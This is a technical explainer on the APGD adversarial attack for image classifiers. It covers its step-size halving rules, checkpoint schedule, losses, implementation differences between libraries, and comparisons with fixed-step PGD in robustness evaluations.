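# The APGD adversarial attack: step sizes, iteration budgets and attack strength

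## Measuring robustness by attacking a model

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, where changing each pixel by a few brightness levels can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Researchers who train models to resist such changes usually test them by attacking them and counting the images they still classify correctly. Auto-PGD (APGD) is one of the standard attacks for this test. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* as a version of an older attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). APGD adjusts its own step size, so the user chooses only the number of iterations.

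### The allowed region and projection

A classifier computes a score for each of K classes from an image x and predicts the class with the highest score. The image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Researchers define a small change by choosing a distance measure and a perturbation radius ε. The allowed region contains every image within distance ε of x whose values stay between 0 and 1. Researchers call these limits on the attacker the threat model. If the classifier labels x correctly but mislabels some image x′ in the allowed region, x′ is an adversarial example for x.

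Two distances are common in the literature. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an l∞ ball of radius ε lets every value change by up to ε at the same time. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and an l2 ball allows a large change in one place only if the rest of the image hardly changes. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) uses ε = 8/255 under l∞ and 0.5 under l2. It takes these values from earlier work, which chose them so that an image's true label should stay the same anywhere in the ball.

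The two radii are on different scales. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 produces an l2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit. Bunzel (2026) therefore treats the l2 setting as the weaker threat in *VanillaBench*.

An attack often steps outside the allowed region, and projection brings it back to the nearest allowed point. Suppose an image has three pixel values, x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.98), with ε = 0.03, and the attack has reached (0.58, 0.19, 1.02). Under l∞, projection clips each value separately. The first value must lie between 0.47 and 0.53, so it becomes 0.53. The second, 0.19, is already within its limits and stays the same. The third could be as high as 1.01 under the ε limit, but no pixel value can exceed 1, so it becomes 1.00. The result is (0.53, 0.19, 1.00).

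Under l2, the same point is 0.09 from x, three times the allowed distance. Projection therefore shrinks all three changes to a third of their size, which gives roughly (0.527, 0.197, 0.993).

### Raising a loss inside the ball

Nobody can try every image in the region, so attacks turn the search into an optimisation problem. They take a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and solve as well as they can:

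maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and every value of x′ in [0, 1]

Here y is the correct class. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model completely and so can compute the gradient ∇L, which gives the rate at which the loss rises with each pixel value.

The simplest attack uses the gradient once. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2015 as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

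x′ = P(x + ε · sign ∇L(x, y))

P is projection, and sign replaces each entry of the gradient by +1, −1 or 0. If the gradient at the three-pixel image is (2.0, −0.5, 0.1), FGSM moves to (0.53, 0.17, 1.01), and projection lowers the last value to 1.00. The third value gets the full step although it affects the loss one-twentieth as much as the first. This is the right choice if the loss is close to linear across the ball, because under l∞ changing one pixel value doesn't limit how far the others can change.

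A neural network's loss usually bends, though, and the gradient at x describes it only near x. PGD therefore takes many steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x(k+1) = P(x(k) + η · sign ∇L(x(k), y))

The step size η sets how far one iteration moves the input before projection, and is conveniently stated as a multiple of ε. With η = ε/4, the first iteration moves the example to (0.5075, 0.1925, 0.9875). If the gradient there has changed sign for the second value, the next step moves that value back up, a correction that FGSM cannot make. At this step size, a pixel value needs four iterations to get from its original level to the edge of its range. With η = 2ε, a single iteration can move it from one edge to the other. Under l2, the gradient divided by its length replaces the sign. The word "descent" comes from minimisation problems, but each step here aims to increase the loss.

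Kurakin and colleagues (2017) and Madry and colleagues (2018) popularised a form of PGD in which η stays the same throughout the run. The run starts either at x or at a random point in the ball. An evaluator can add restarts, which are new runs from other starting points, and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. Madry and colleagues also used PGD for defence, by training a model on the adversarial examples that the attack finds. The most robust models in Croce and Hein's survey all relied on variations of this method, called adversarial training.

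### Three losses

An attack tries to increase only the loss it is given, and three losses recur in work on APGD. All three are computed from the classifier's raw scores, called logits, where z_i is the logit of class i.

Cross-entropy (CE) is the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, and raising it lowers the probability p_y that the model assigns to the correct class:

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

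The margin loss, or CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, measures the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival, so that a positive value means a wrong answer:

CW = −z_y + max_{i≠y} z_i

Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides that margin by another difference of logits so that the overall scale of the scores drops out:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

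The symbols π1, π2 and π3 denote the classes with the highest, second-highest and third-highest logits. DLR lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and becomes positive once another class has a higher logit than the correct one. The denominator also influences the search, since the loss is higher when the second-highest logit is close to the highest and the third is much lower.

The targeted version pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

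Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The denominator of the targeted DLR loss averages the third and fourth logits. With the original denominator, a target that ranked third would make the numerator and denominator equal, so the loss would stay at −1 and give the attack no gradient to follow. DLR requires at least three classes, and the targeted form requires at least four.

To see what the scaling does, suppose a four-class model outputs the logits 4, 3, 1 and 0 for an image, the first class is correct, and the targeted attack aims at the third. A second model always outputs ten times the first model's logits, so it predicts the same class for every image.

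| Loss | Logits 4, 3, 1, 0 | Logits 40, 30, 10, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.362 | 0.000045 |
| CW | −1 | −10 |
| DLR | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| Targeted DLR | −0.857 | −0.857 |

The two models are equally easy to fool, but cross-entropy is almost flat on the second, and its gradient can round to zero in floating-point arithmetic. The CW loss keeps its gradient here but still changes with the scale of the logits. Both forms of the DLR loss are unaffected by that scale.

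### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

A defender would like to know the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Croce and colleagues note that computing this share exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Evaluators therefore run an attack and report the share of inputs still classified correctly afterwards, which is the robust accuracy found in most papers.

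A successful attack is conclusive because anyone can feed the altered image to the model and see the wrong answer. When an attack fails, the evaluator learns only that this search, with this loss, step size and number of iterations, found no adversarial example. One may still exist elsewhere in the ball. The measured robust accuracy can therefore be higher than the true value on the same test inputs, but never lower. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) makes the same point about today's strongest attacks, noting that better ones may remain undiscovered.

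The CIFAR-10 model that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 classifies 87.14% of unaltered test images correctly. They reported a robust accuracy of 47.04%. In 2020, Croce and Hein attacked the same model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two versions of APGD. They measured 44.04%, which is a tighter upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

Some models also have a lower bound on their robust accuracy, obtained with certification methods, which prove that no adversarial example exists around particular inputs. One model for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points. The two bounds are rarely this close. Certified bounds are often far below the true figure, especially for models trained without certification,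 so Croce and colleagues publish only upper bounds.

The people who propose a defence usually run the first attack on it themselves, and a weaker attack gives them a better result. A poorly chosen step size or too few iterations can therefore make a model look more robust than it is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes robust accuracy as particularly sensitive to how the evaluator configures and implements the attack.

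Croce and Hein re-evaluated 49 deterministic models from recent papers with AutoAttack and found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, and one MNIST model fell from 64.25% to zero. The exception was a model by Qin and colleagues, who had used PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts; their figure differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 points. Step size alone cannot explain these gaps, because AutoAttack also changes the loss and adds other kinds of attack.

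### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack came out of the same 2020 paper as APGD. Its standard version runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break:

- **APGD on cross-entropy**, untargeted, with one run of 100 iterations.
- **APGD on the targeted DLR loss**, with 100 iterations against each of nine wrong classes, the ones with the highest scores on the original image.
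- **Targeted FAB**, also with nine target classes and 100 iterations each. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, whereas APGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed radius.
- **Square Attack**, a random search with 5,000 queries. It reads only the model's scores and needs no gradients, which helps where gradients mislead.

Croce and Hein preferred the targeted form of the DLR attack because it gave a lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The comparison used nine targeted runs and five untargeted ones, so some of the advantage may come from the extra runs. Even so, a drop such as that from 48.41% to 35.93% on one CIFAR-10 model is hard to explain by four extra runs. Croce and Hein's public code, *AutoAttack* (2020), also includes a slower version with more restarts, and a version for models with random components that averages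 the gradient over 20 passes.

Evaluators with limited computing power trim the standard test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped the FAB attack, cut the iterations from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies were about 0.5% above the published ones, but because it made all three changes together, we can't tell how much of the difference came from using fewer iterations.

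The published figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. Its maintainers themselves run AutoAttack on submitted models. They admit only models that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. As of May 2026, Croce and colleagues still prescribed the full AutoAttack for the standard l∞ evaluation, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the benchmark's standard tool.

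RobustBench's maintainers do not treat AutoAttack's figure as final. They list the best known robust accuracy, the lowest that any attack has achieved, in a separate column, and they welcome adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. In the April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 l∞ table, a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first, with 73.71% in both columns. Amini and colleagues added an operator called MeanSparse to that model, which changes its internal features after training. AutoAttack then gave 75.28%, an apparent gain of more than a point and a half, but APGD lowered the figure to 73.10% when evaluators used a differentiable approximation of the operator to compute gradients. The accuracy of a 2021 model by Kang and colleagues fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%, after evaluators ran APGD on a related model and transferred the resulting images. In July 2026,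 Bunzel named the MeanSparse model as the most robust on the CIFAR-10 track, at 75.28%, but it ranks first only by AutoAttack accuracy and second by best known robust accuracy.

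## How APGD works, step by step

Croce and Hein designed APGD to correct three faults in the usual form of PGD. First, PGD uses a fixed step size, which doesn't guarantee convergence even on convex problems, and on neural networks the result depends heavily on the value the user picks. Second, the steps don't depend on the iteration budget, N, so a run of 1,000 iterations begins with the same steps as a run of 50. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the step is extremely small, and that extremely small steps don't give better final results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of how strong a PGD attack is. Third, PGD keeps the same step size whether the loss is rising steadily or oscillating.

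The problem with a fixed step size appears even with a single pixel value. Suppose the loss is highest when the value is 0.3ε above its original level, and decreases on both sides. PGD with η = 2ε starts at the original level and jumps to the upper edge of the range, +ε. The gradient there points down, so the next step takes the value to −ε, and it alternates between the two edges for the rest of the run. With η = ε/4, it alternates between 0.25ε and 0.5ε, which is much closer to the peak. A smaller step would get closer still, but it takes longer to cross the range, and on a more complex loss it tends to climb to the nearest local maximum, which may not be the highest one in the ball.

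APGD starts with the large step and halves it when the search stops making progress.

### The algorithm

Write s(x) for the direction of a PGD step, which is the gradient's sign under l∞ and the gradient divided by its length under l2. The user supplies a starting point x(0) and a budget N, from which APGD computes a list of checkpoints, the iterations at which it may halve the step. Croce and Hein's Algorithm 1 then runs as follows:

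1. Set η = 2ε and take one ordinary PGD step, x(1) = P(x(0) + η · s(x(0))).
2. Store whichever of x(0) and x(1) has the higher loss as x_max, and store its loss as L_max.
3. For k = 1, 2, …, N − 1:
   - compute a trial point, z(k+1) = P(x(k) + η · s(x(k)));
   - combine it with the previous move, x(k+1) = P(x(k) + 0.75 · (z(k+1) − x(k)) + 0.25 · (x(k) − x(k−1)));
   - if x(k+1) has a higher loss than L_max, update x_max and L_max;
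   - if k is a checkpoint and either of two halving rules applies, halve η and replace x(k+1) by x_max.
4. Return x_max and L_max.

The trial point z(k+1) is where plain PGD would move. Under l∞ with η = 2ε, the trial point puts every pixel value with a non-zero gradient at an edge of its range. APGD moves only a fraction α = 0.75 of the way to the trial point, then adds 1 − α = 0.25 of its previous move as a momentum term. Croce and Hein included this term to keep some influence from the previous direction, because the early steps are so large.

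The update needs two projections because momentum can push the example out of the allowed region. The points x(k) and z(k+1) both lie inside the region, as does the line segment between them, but adding a quarter of the previous move can carry the result outside.

In the one-pixel example, APGD also jumps to +ε on its first step, since there is no earlier move to add. At +ε the gradient points down and the trial point is −ε. The update gives

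ε + 0.75 · (−2ε) + 0.25 · ε = −0.25ε

where plain PGD would have gone all the way to −ε. The next values are 0.375ε, −0.5ε and 0.41ε, and the search then settles into a swing between roughly −0.43ε and 0.43ε. This is half as wide as the swing of plain PGD, but it still passes over the peak every time.

When a value is away from the edges of its allowed range, the effect of momentum depends on whether the gradient keeps the same sign. If it does, the length v of each move satisfies v = 0.75η + 0.25v, so the moves build up to the full step η. If the sign flips at every iteration, v = 0.75η − 0.25v, so momentum shortens the moves to 0.6η.

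### The best point and the return to it

A step can lower the objective as well as raise it, so APGD records the best point found so far. In the example, the search reaches its best point, 0.375ε, on the third step and doesn't improve on it while the step size stays at 2ε. Whenever APGD halves the step size, it returns to the best point and continues from there. Croce and Hein reason that a smaller step size makes the search more local, so it should take place around the best candidate so far. They call this a restart from the best point, but unlike a random restart, it continues the same run.

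APGD does not clear the momentum when it returns to x_max. Algorithm 1 computes the next move from x_max, but the momentum term still contains a quarter of the distance between x_max and the point the search occupied one iteration before the return. Suppose the one-pixel search is at −0.43ε when APGD returns it to x_max, at 0.375ε, and cuts the step to ε. The new step alone would take the value to −0.375ε, but the leftover momentum adds about 0.2ε, so the search lands at −0.17ε. The effect fades within a few iterations.

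The point with the highest loss isn't always an adversarial example, even when the run has found one. For example, a three-class model could assign probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 at one point in a run, with the correct class first. The model classifies this point correctly, and the cross-entropy is 1.05. If the probabilities at another point in the run are 0.45, 0.55 and 0, the model misclassifies it, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80, so Algorithm 1 would return the first point. This can't happen with the CW loss or the untargeted DLR loss, because they are positive only when the model misclassifies the point.

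Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks for PyTorch, handles this case by storing misclassified points separately from the point with the highest loss. It counts an image as broken if the model misclassified it at any iteration. The run continues to the end of its iteration budget even after a success, but later restarts skip images already broken.

### The two halving rules

Let w(j) be the jth checkpoint, with w(0) = 0. Let η(k) be the step size in use at iteration k, and L_max(k) the highest loss found in the first k iterations. At checkpoint w(j), APGD halves the step size if at least one of two conditions holds.

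The first is a 75% rule:

Σ 1[L(x(i+1)) > L(x(i))] < 0.75 · (w(j) − w(j−1)), summed over i = w(j−1), …, w(j) − 1

The sum counts how many of the steps taken since the last checkpoint raised the loss. If fewer than 75% of them did, APGD halves the step size. This threshold, ρ, is a separate constant from α, although both have the same value.

In the one-pixel example with N = 100, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 22. Because the value keeps swinging across the peak, the loss rises on only 11 of those 22 steps, fewer than the 17 needed to keep the step size. APGD therefore reduces the step size to ε and moves the value back to 0.375ε. The value then swings over a narrower range, from −0.16ε to 0.44ε, but the loss still rises on only about half the steps, so APGD reduces the step size again at the next checkpoint, to η = ε/2. The search soon comes within 0.04ε of the peak, closer than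 with either of the larger step sizes.

The 75% rule counts how many steps raise the loss but ignores the size of each rise. It therefore passes a run whose loss rises by 0.0001 at every step and fails one that makes large gains on 70% of its steps. The rule can also miss a cycle. Suppose the loss climbs from 0.9 to 1.3 over four steps, drops back to 0.9 on the fifth, and repeats. The rule leaves the step size unchanged because 80% of the steps raise the loss, even though the loss never exceeds 1.3.

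A stagnation rule catches this case:

η(w(j−1)) = η(w(j)) and L_max(w(j−1)) = L_max(w(j))

This rule applies when APGD did not halve the step at the previous checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then. It therefore never applies at the checkpoint directly after a halving. If the 75% rule never applies during a run, APGD can halve the step at every other checkpoint at most, which allows up to four halvings and a final step no smaller than ε/8. Smaller steps occur only in runs where the loss failed to rise on more than a quarter of the steps in some period.

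Neither rule requires extra forward or backward passes, because both only compare losses that APGD has already computed. Each iteration takes one forward pass for the loss and one backward pass for the gradient. In Torchattacks, each image in a batch has its own step size, so at the same checkpoint one image may keep a step size of 2ε while another's drops to ε/8.

### Where the checkpoints fall

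APGD places the checkpoints at fixed fractions of the budget. The jth checkpoint is w(j) = ⌈p(j) · N⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The fraction p(j) is the sum of the first j period lengths, d(1) to d(j), and these follow the rule

d(1) = 0.22 and d(j+1) = max(d(j) − 0.03, 0.06)

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iteration budget. Each later period between checkpoints is shorter than the one before by 3% of the budget, down to a minimum of 6%. The periods are therefore 22%, 19%, 16%, 13%, 10%, 7%, 6% and 6% of the budget, which puts the checkpoints at 22%, 41%, 57%, 70%, 80%, 87%, 93% and 99%.

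| Checkpoint, N = 100 | Checkpoint, N = 1,000 | Rises needed to pass the 75% rule, N = 100 | Smallest possible step afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 220 | 17 of 22 | ε |
| 41 | 410 | 15 of 19 | ε/2 |
| 57 | 570 | 12 of 16 | ε/4 |
| 70 | 700 | 10 of 13 | ε/8 |
| 80 | 800 | 8 of 10 | ε/16 |
| 87 | 870 | 6 of 7 | ε/32 |
| 93 | 930 | 5 of 6 | ε/64 |
| 99 | 990 | 5 of 6 | ε/128 |

The formula gives at most eight checkpoints for any N, so APGD can halve the step at most eight times, from 2ε down to 2ε/2⁸ = ε/128. For the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, the step starts at 16 brightness levels and can shrink to a sixteenth of a level.

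With N = 100, the smallest step the printed algorithm can use is ε/64. It never takes a step of ε/128 because its loop ends at k = 99, and the check at iteration 99 comes after the last point has been computed. With N = 1,000, nine iterations remain after the last checkpoint.

The schedule sets only the earliest point at which APGD can use each step size. If enough steps raise the loss and the best value keeps improving, APGD can stay at a step size of 2ε for the whole run.

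Croce and Hein describe the schedule as a gradual move from exploration to exploitation. While the step is large, the search can cross the ball in an iteration or two and sample regions far apart. Once the step is small, the search moves toward a nearby local maximum, improving more often but by smaller amounts. Croce and Hein made the first period long to allow exploration, because random restarts are known to help PGD, which suggests that covering the whole ball matters. Later checkpoints are closer together, with four of the eight in the last fifth of the budget (counting the one at 80%), so the step can shrink quickly near the end.

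Croce and Hein call APGD parameter-free because the user chooses only N, but the method still contains constants: α, ρ, the initial step size of 2ε, and the three numbers in the checkpoint formula. They acknowledge that users could adjust these constants, but they kept the same values for every model and dataset. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* describes the attack with the same values.

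### What "budget-aware" means

Croce and Hein call APGD budget-aware because N affects the run from the first checkpoint onwards. Suppose an evaluator attacks the same image twice from the same starting point, once with N = 100 and once with N = 1,000. The runs are identical until the shorter one reaches its first checkpoint at iteration 22. The shorter run may then reduce its step size, which may be down to ε/64 by iteration 94. The longer run has its first checkpoint at iteration 220, so it takes its first 100 steps with a step size of 2ε.

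An evaluator therefore can't measure the strength of a 100-iteration attack by running APGD for 1,000 iterations and counting the images broken by iteration 100. The first 100 iterations of the long run amount to PGD with momentum and a fixed step of 2ε, without the refinement that a real 100-iteration run would include. Adding iterations to a finished run doesn't work either, because two runs of 100 iterations, the second starting where the first ended, go through the large steps twice, whereas a single run of 200 goes through them once and spends twice as long at each stage. To compare budgets properly, an evaluator has to run the attack again for each value of N.

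Croce and Hein ran APGD with budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations. They attacked 1,000 test images on each of four robust models, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, and plotted the best cross-entropy loss found so far. With a larger budget, the loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher. They attribute both effects to the longer exploration phase. PGD with a fixed step levelled off at a lower loss whichever step size they tried.

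A larger budget gives APGD more iterations at each step size, but under the published formula it doesn't make the final search finer. The smallest step is ε/128 for both 1,000 and 100,000 iterations. The extra iterations let the search move farther with small steps. With N = 100, a run that has halved its step seven times has six iterations at ε/64, enough to move a pixel value by about 0.09ε. With N = 1,000, it has 60 such iterations and can move the value by about 0.94ε. Where the shorter run ends therefore depends largely on the region it has reached by the last few checkpoints, while the longer run still has time to move some way from there.

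### How implementations differ

Croce and Hein's released code and Torchattacks both calculate period lengths in whole iterations. The first period is 0.22N, each later one is 0.03N shorter, and the minimum is 0.06N. Both implementations round these three numbers down and replace any zero with one. For N = 100, this gives 22, 3 and 6, so the checks come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 iterations, as in the paper. One iteration remains after the last check, so a 100-iteration run of the code can take a single step of ε/128, unlike a run of the printed algorithm.

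The rounding matters much more with small budgets. For N = 50, the code rounds the reduction of 1.5 iterations down to 1, so the periods shrink too slowly and only five checks fit into the run. For N = 25, it raises the reduction from 0 to 1 and rounds the minimum down to 1, so it checks after every iteration from iteration 14 onwards.

| Budget N | Checks in the code | Smallest step the run can use |
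|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | ε/128 |
| 25 | 15 | ε/8,192 |
| 50 | 5 | ε/16 |
| 100 | 8 | ε/128 |
| 1,000 | 8 | ε/128 |

The published formula allows at most eight halvings, but the code doesn't keep to that limit at every budget. A 25-iteration run can shrink its step until the iterate hardly moves, while a 50-iteration run can't go below ε/16. Comparing APGD at 25, 50 and 100 iterations with this code therefore changes the range of step sizes as well as the budget.

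The default iteration budget also depends on the library. AutoAttack runs APGD for 100 iterations, but Torchattacks defaults to 10, with one run and the cross-entropy loss. With 10 iterations, the first check comes after two iterations and the rest come after every iteration. When the period is one iteration, the 75% rule halves the step whenever the latest iteration failed to raise the loss, so there is hardly any exploration phase left. A paper that reports "APGD with default settings" may therefore mean either of two quite different attacks, and readers need to know the library or the number of iterations to tell which.

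Torchattacks departs from the printed rules in a few smaller ways:

- It halves the step when exactly 75% of the steps raised the loss, whereas the paper requires fewer than 75%. With N = 100 this affects only the period from 41 to 57, where 12 rises out of 16 are enough in the paper and 13 are necessary in the code.
- It switches off the stagnation rule at the first checkpoint. In the paper's formula the rule can already apply there.
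- It has no earlier loss to compare with the loss after the first step, and uses zero instead. Cross-entropy is positive, so the first step always counts as a rise. The DLR loss is not positive for a correctly classified image, so the first step counts as a failure unless it has already fooled the model.

The last of these is negligible in a 100-iteration run, where it affects one step in 22. In a 10-iteration run with the DLR loss, it makes the first check fail for every image that survived the first step, because the check requires both of the first two steps to count as rises. The step size then drops to ε after two iterations, regardless of the search's progress.

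Torchattacks also chooses the starting point, which Algorithm 1 leaves to the user. Under l2, it picks a random direction and starts at distance ε from the original image. Under l∞, it draws a random change for each pixel value and scales the changes so that the largest equals ε. In both cases, it then clips the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Because the starting point is random, changing the seed can change which images the attack succeeds on, even with a single run. When the attack fails on an image, the library returns the original image, so the output doesn't show how far the loss rose.

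### A different attack called APGD

Some papers use the same abbreviation for "adaptive PGD", an attack on randomised ensembles, which pick one of several classifiers at random for each input. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, use "APGD" for ordinary PGD applied to the expected loss, which is the average of the classifiers' losses weighted by the probability of picking each one. With a small number of classifiers, an attacker can compute this average exactly, without sampling. "Adaptive" means that the attacker has adapted the loss to the defence. The attack keeps the step size fixed, has no checkpoints and doesn't return to the best point.

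Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that this attack can miss an existing adversarial example even when every member classifies the original input correctly, because it averages gradients across members. Suppose an ensemble contains two linear classifiers, each picked half the time, under an l2 limit of ε. Moving the input 0.9ε to the right fools one classifier, and moving it 0.9ε upwards fools the other, so either move would make the ensemble wrong half the time. At the original input, the averaged gradient points diagonally between these two directions. A diagonal move of length ε goes only 0.71ε in each direction, so it fools neither classifier.

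Dbouk and Shanbhag tested ensembles of two networks on CIFAR-10. The ensembles looked clearly more robust than a single adversarially trained network under adaptive PGD, but less robust under an attack designed for such ensembles. This result is evidence against attacking the averaged loss, but it doesn't test Croce and Hein's step-size rules. Auto-PGD could still have the same problem on that loss, because halving the step doesn't change the direction of the averaged gradient.

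## Is APGD stronger than gradient descent with a fixed step?

With the same number of iterations, APGD usually leaves fewer images correctly classified than fixed-step PGD, but on most models the difference is a few tenths of a percentage point. The 2020 paper that introduced APGD contains the largest comparison. A 2025 paper reached the opposite conclusion, though some of its APGD figures conflict with those of other groups.

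### The comparison on 43 models

Croce and Hein ran APGD and six versions of PGD on 43 models built to resist l∞ attacks: 31 for CIFAR-10, nine for MNIST, two for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet. The PGD versions used a fixed step of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, each with and without APGD's momentum term. Every attack ran five times on each image, for 100 iterations each time, and they repeated the comparison for each of the three losses. The table counts the models on which APGD did at least as well as the best of the six PGD versions. It also gives average robust accuracies for APGD and for PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, the PGD version that was most often the best.

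| Loss | Models where APGD matched or beat all six | Average, APGD | Average, PGD with momentum, ε/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.00% | 54.84% |
| CW | 37 of 43 | 49.46% | 50.42% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 48.53% | 50.47% |

The average gains are 0.84, 0.96 and 1.94 points, and a few models account for much of them. With cross-entropy, the median gain over PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4 is only 0.25 points, or 25 images in a test set of 10,000. The robust accuracy of Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, a typical case, fell from 44.81% to 44.56%. That of a model by Mustafa and colleagues fell from 13.33% to 4.48%, which accounts for about a quarter of the total gain. With the DLR loss, three models that each fell by 12 or 13 points together account for nearly half of the total.

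APGD's gain is small but consistent. With cross-entropy, APGD did worse than PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4 on only two of the 43 models, and on one of those by just 0.02 points.

APGD faces a harder test when it is compared with the best of six PGD versions for each model. An evaluator can find that version only by running all six, which takes six times the computation. With cross-entropy, APGD's median advantage then shrinks to 0.13 points. The average bound is slightly tighter with the best PGD versions, at 53.64% against 54.00% for APGD. Six models account for PGD's lead on average. On each of them, plain PGD with the very large step of 2ε beat APGD by 2 to 7 points.

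Few evaluators do that, and a single fixed step can be a poor choice for a particular model. On a model by Zhang and Xu, PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4 left 71.48% of images correctly classified, while plain PGD with a step of 2ε left 62.52%. On a model by Shafahi and colleagues, plain PGD with 2ε left 48.83%, while momentum with ε/10 left 43.63%. Someone who used one setting everywhere would have overestimated the robustness of one of these models by at least five points. APGD, with the same settings on all 43 models, came within 0.1 points of the best PGD version or beat it on 37. It did worse on the other six, including the Zhang and Xu model, where it left 69.36%. Because the best fixed step varies so much between models, Croce and Hein consider an attack without a user-chosen step essential for reliable evaluation.

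Three of the PGD versions include momentum, so the comparison also shows how much of APGD's gain comes from the rest of the algorithm. On the CIFAR-10 model by Madry and colleagues, adding momentum to PGD at ε/4 changed robust accuracy by 0.02 points. On an MNIST model by Wong and colleagues, momentum lowered robust accuracy from 87.40% to 86.30%, and APGD lowered it further to 84.74%. The step-size rule and the return to the best point together produce this further drop, but Croce and Hein did not test them separately.

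The three step sizes leave a wide gap between ε/4 and 2ε, where a better fixed step might lie. Croce and Hein covered that gap in their four-model test of iteration budgets, which included seven fixed steps from 2ε to ε/100. APGD reached a higher loss and, in nearly every case, left fewer images correctly classified. They also tested six models trained against l2 attacks, where APGD did best on four with cross-entropy, five with CW and four with DLR.

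### A contrary result from 2025

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) argues that PGD with a fixed step is often stronger than APGD. The paper mainly proposes saving computation by stopping PGD when it returns to a point it has already visited. To show that PGD is worth speeding up, the paper compares it with APGD on seven RobustBench models, using cross-entropy loss and ε = 8/255.

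Their PGD started at the original image and ran for up to 500 iterations with a step of ε/4 and no momentum. They used AutoAttack's code for APGD, with five runs of 100 iterations each. Their iteration counts confirm that both attacks had the same limit of 500 iterations per image. In the table, the models have their RobustBench names, and a positive difference means PGD was stronger.

| Model | Dataset | APGD | PGD, step ε/4 | Difference |
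|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 56.48% | 45.02% | +11.46 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-10 | 70.09% | 59.05% | +11.04 |
| Improving_trades | CIFAR-100 | 51.01% | 40.30% | +10.71 |
| Carmon2019 | CIFAR-10 | 69.35% | 62.02% | +7.33 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.41% | 48.19% | +0.22 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-100 | 38.46% | 38.93% | −0.47 |
| R18_ddpm | CIFAR-10 | 58.38% | 59.61% | −1.23 |

On three of the seven models, APGD and PGD differ by at most about 1.3 points, and APGD is ahead on two of them. On the other four, PGD leads by 7 to 11 points, far more than the two attacks usually differed in the 2020 comparison.

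Carmon2019 appears in both papers, so their results for it can be compared directly. Croce and Hein measured 61.74% robust accuracy with a single 100-iteration run of APGD on cross-entropy, and 61.47% with five runs. Doldo and colleagues report 69.35% with five runs. Apart from small differences between random starting points, five runs should be at least as strong an attack as one. The figure from Doldo and colleagues is almost eight points too high, or nearly 800 test images.

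The two papers' results for this model disagree only on APGD. Both give its accuracy on unaltered images as 89.69%. For plain PGD with a step of ε/4, Croce and Hein measured 61.86%, close to the 62.02% in the table above. Square Attack, which never uses a gradient, lowered accuracy to 66.63% in the 2020 tests. It would be very surprising for a working gradient attack to be weaker than Square Attack on a model where plain PGD lowers accuracy to about 62%.

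A third group, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), ran APGD on Carmon2019 in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*. They used five runs of 100 iterations with the CW loss and reported a success rate of 39.59%. This rate includes images that the model already misclassified, so it corresponds to a robust accuracy of 60.41%. Croce and Hein had measured 60.48% with the same loss and budget.

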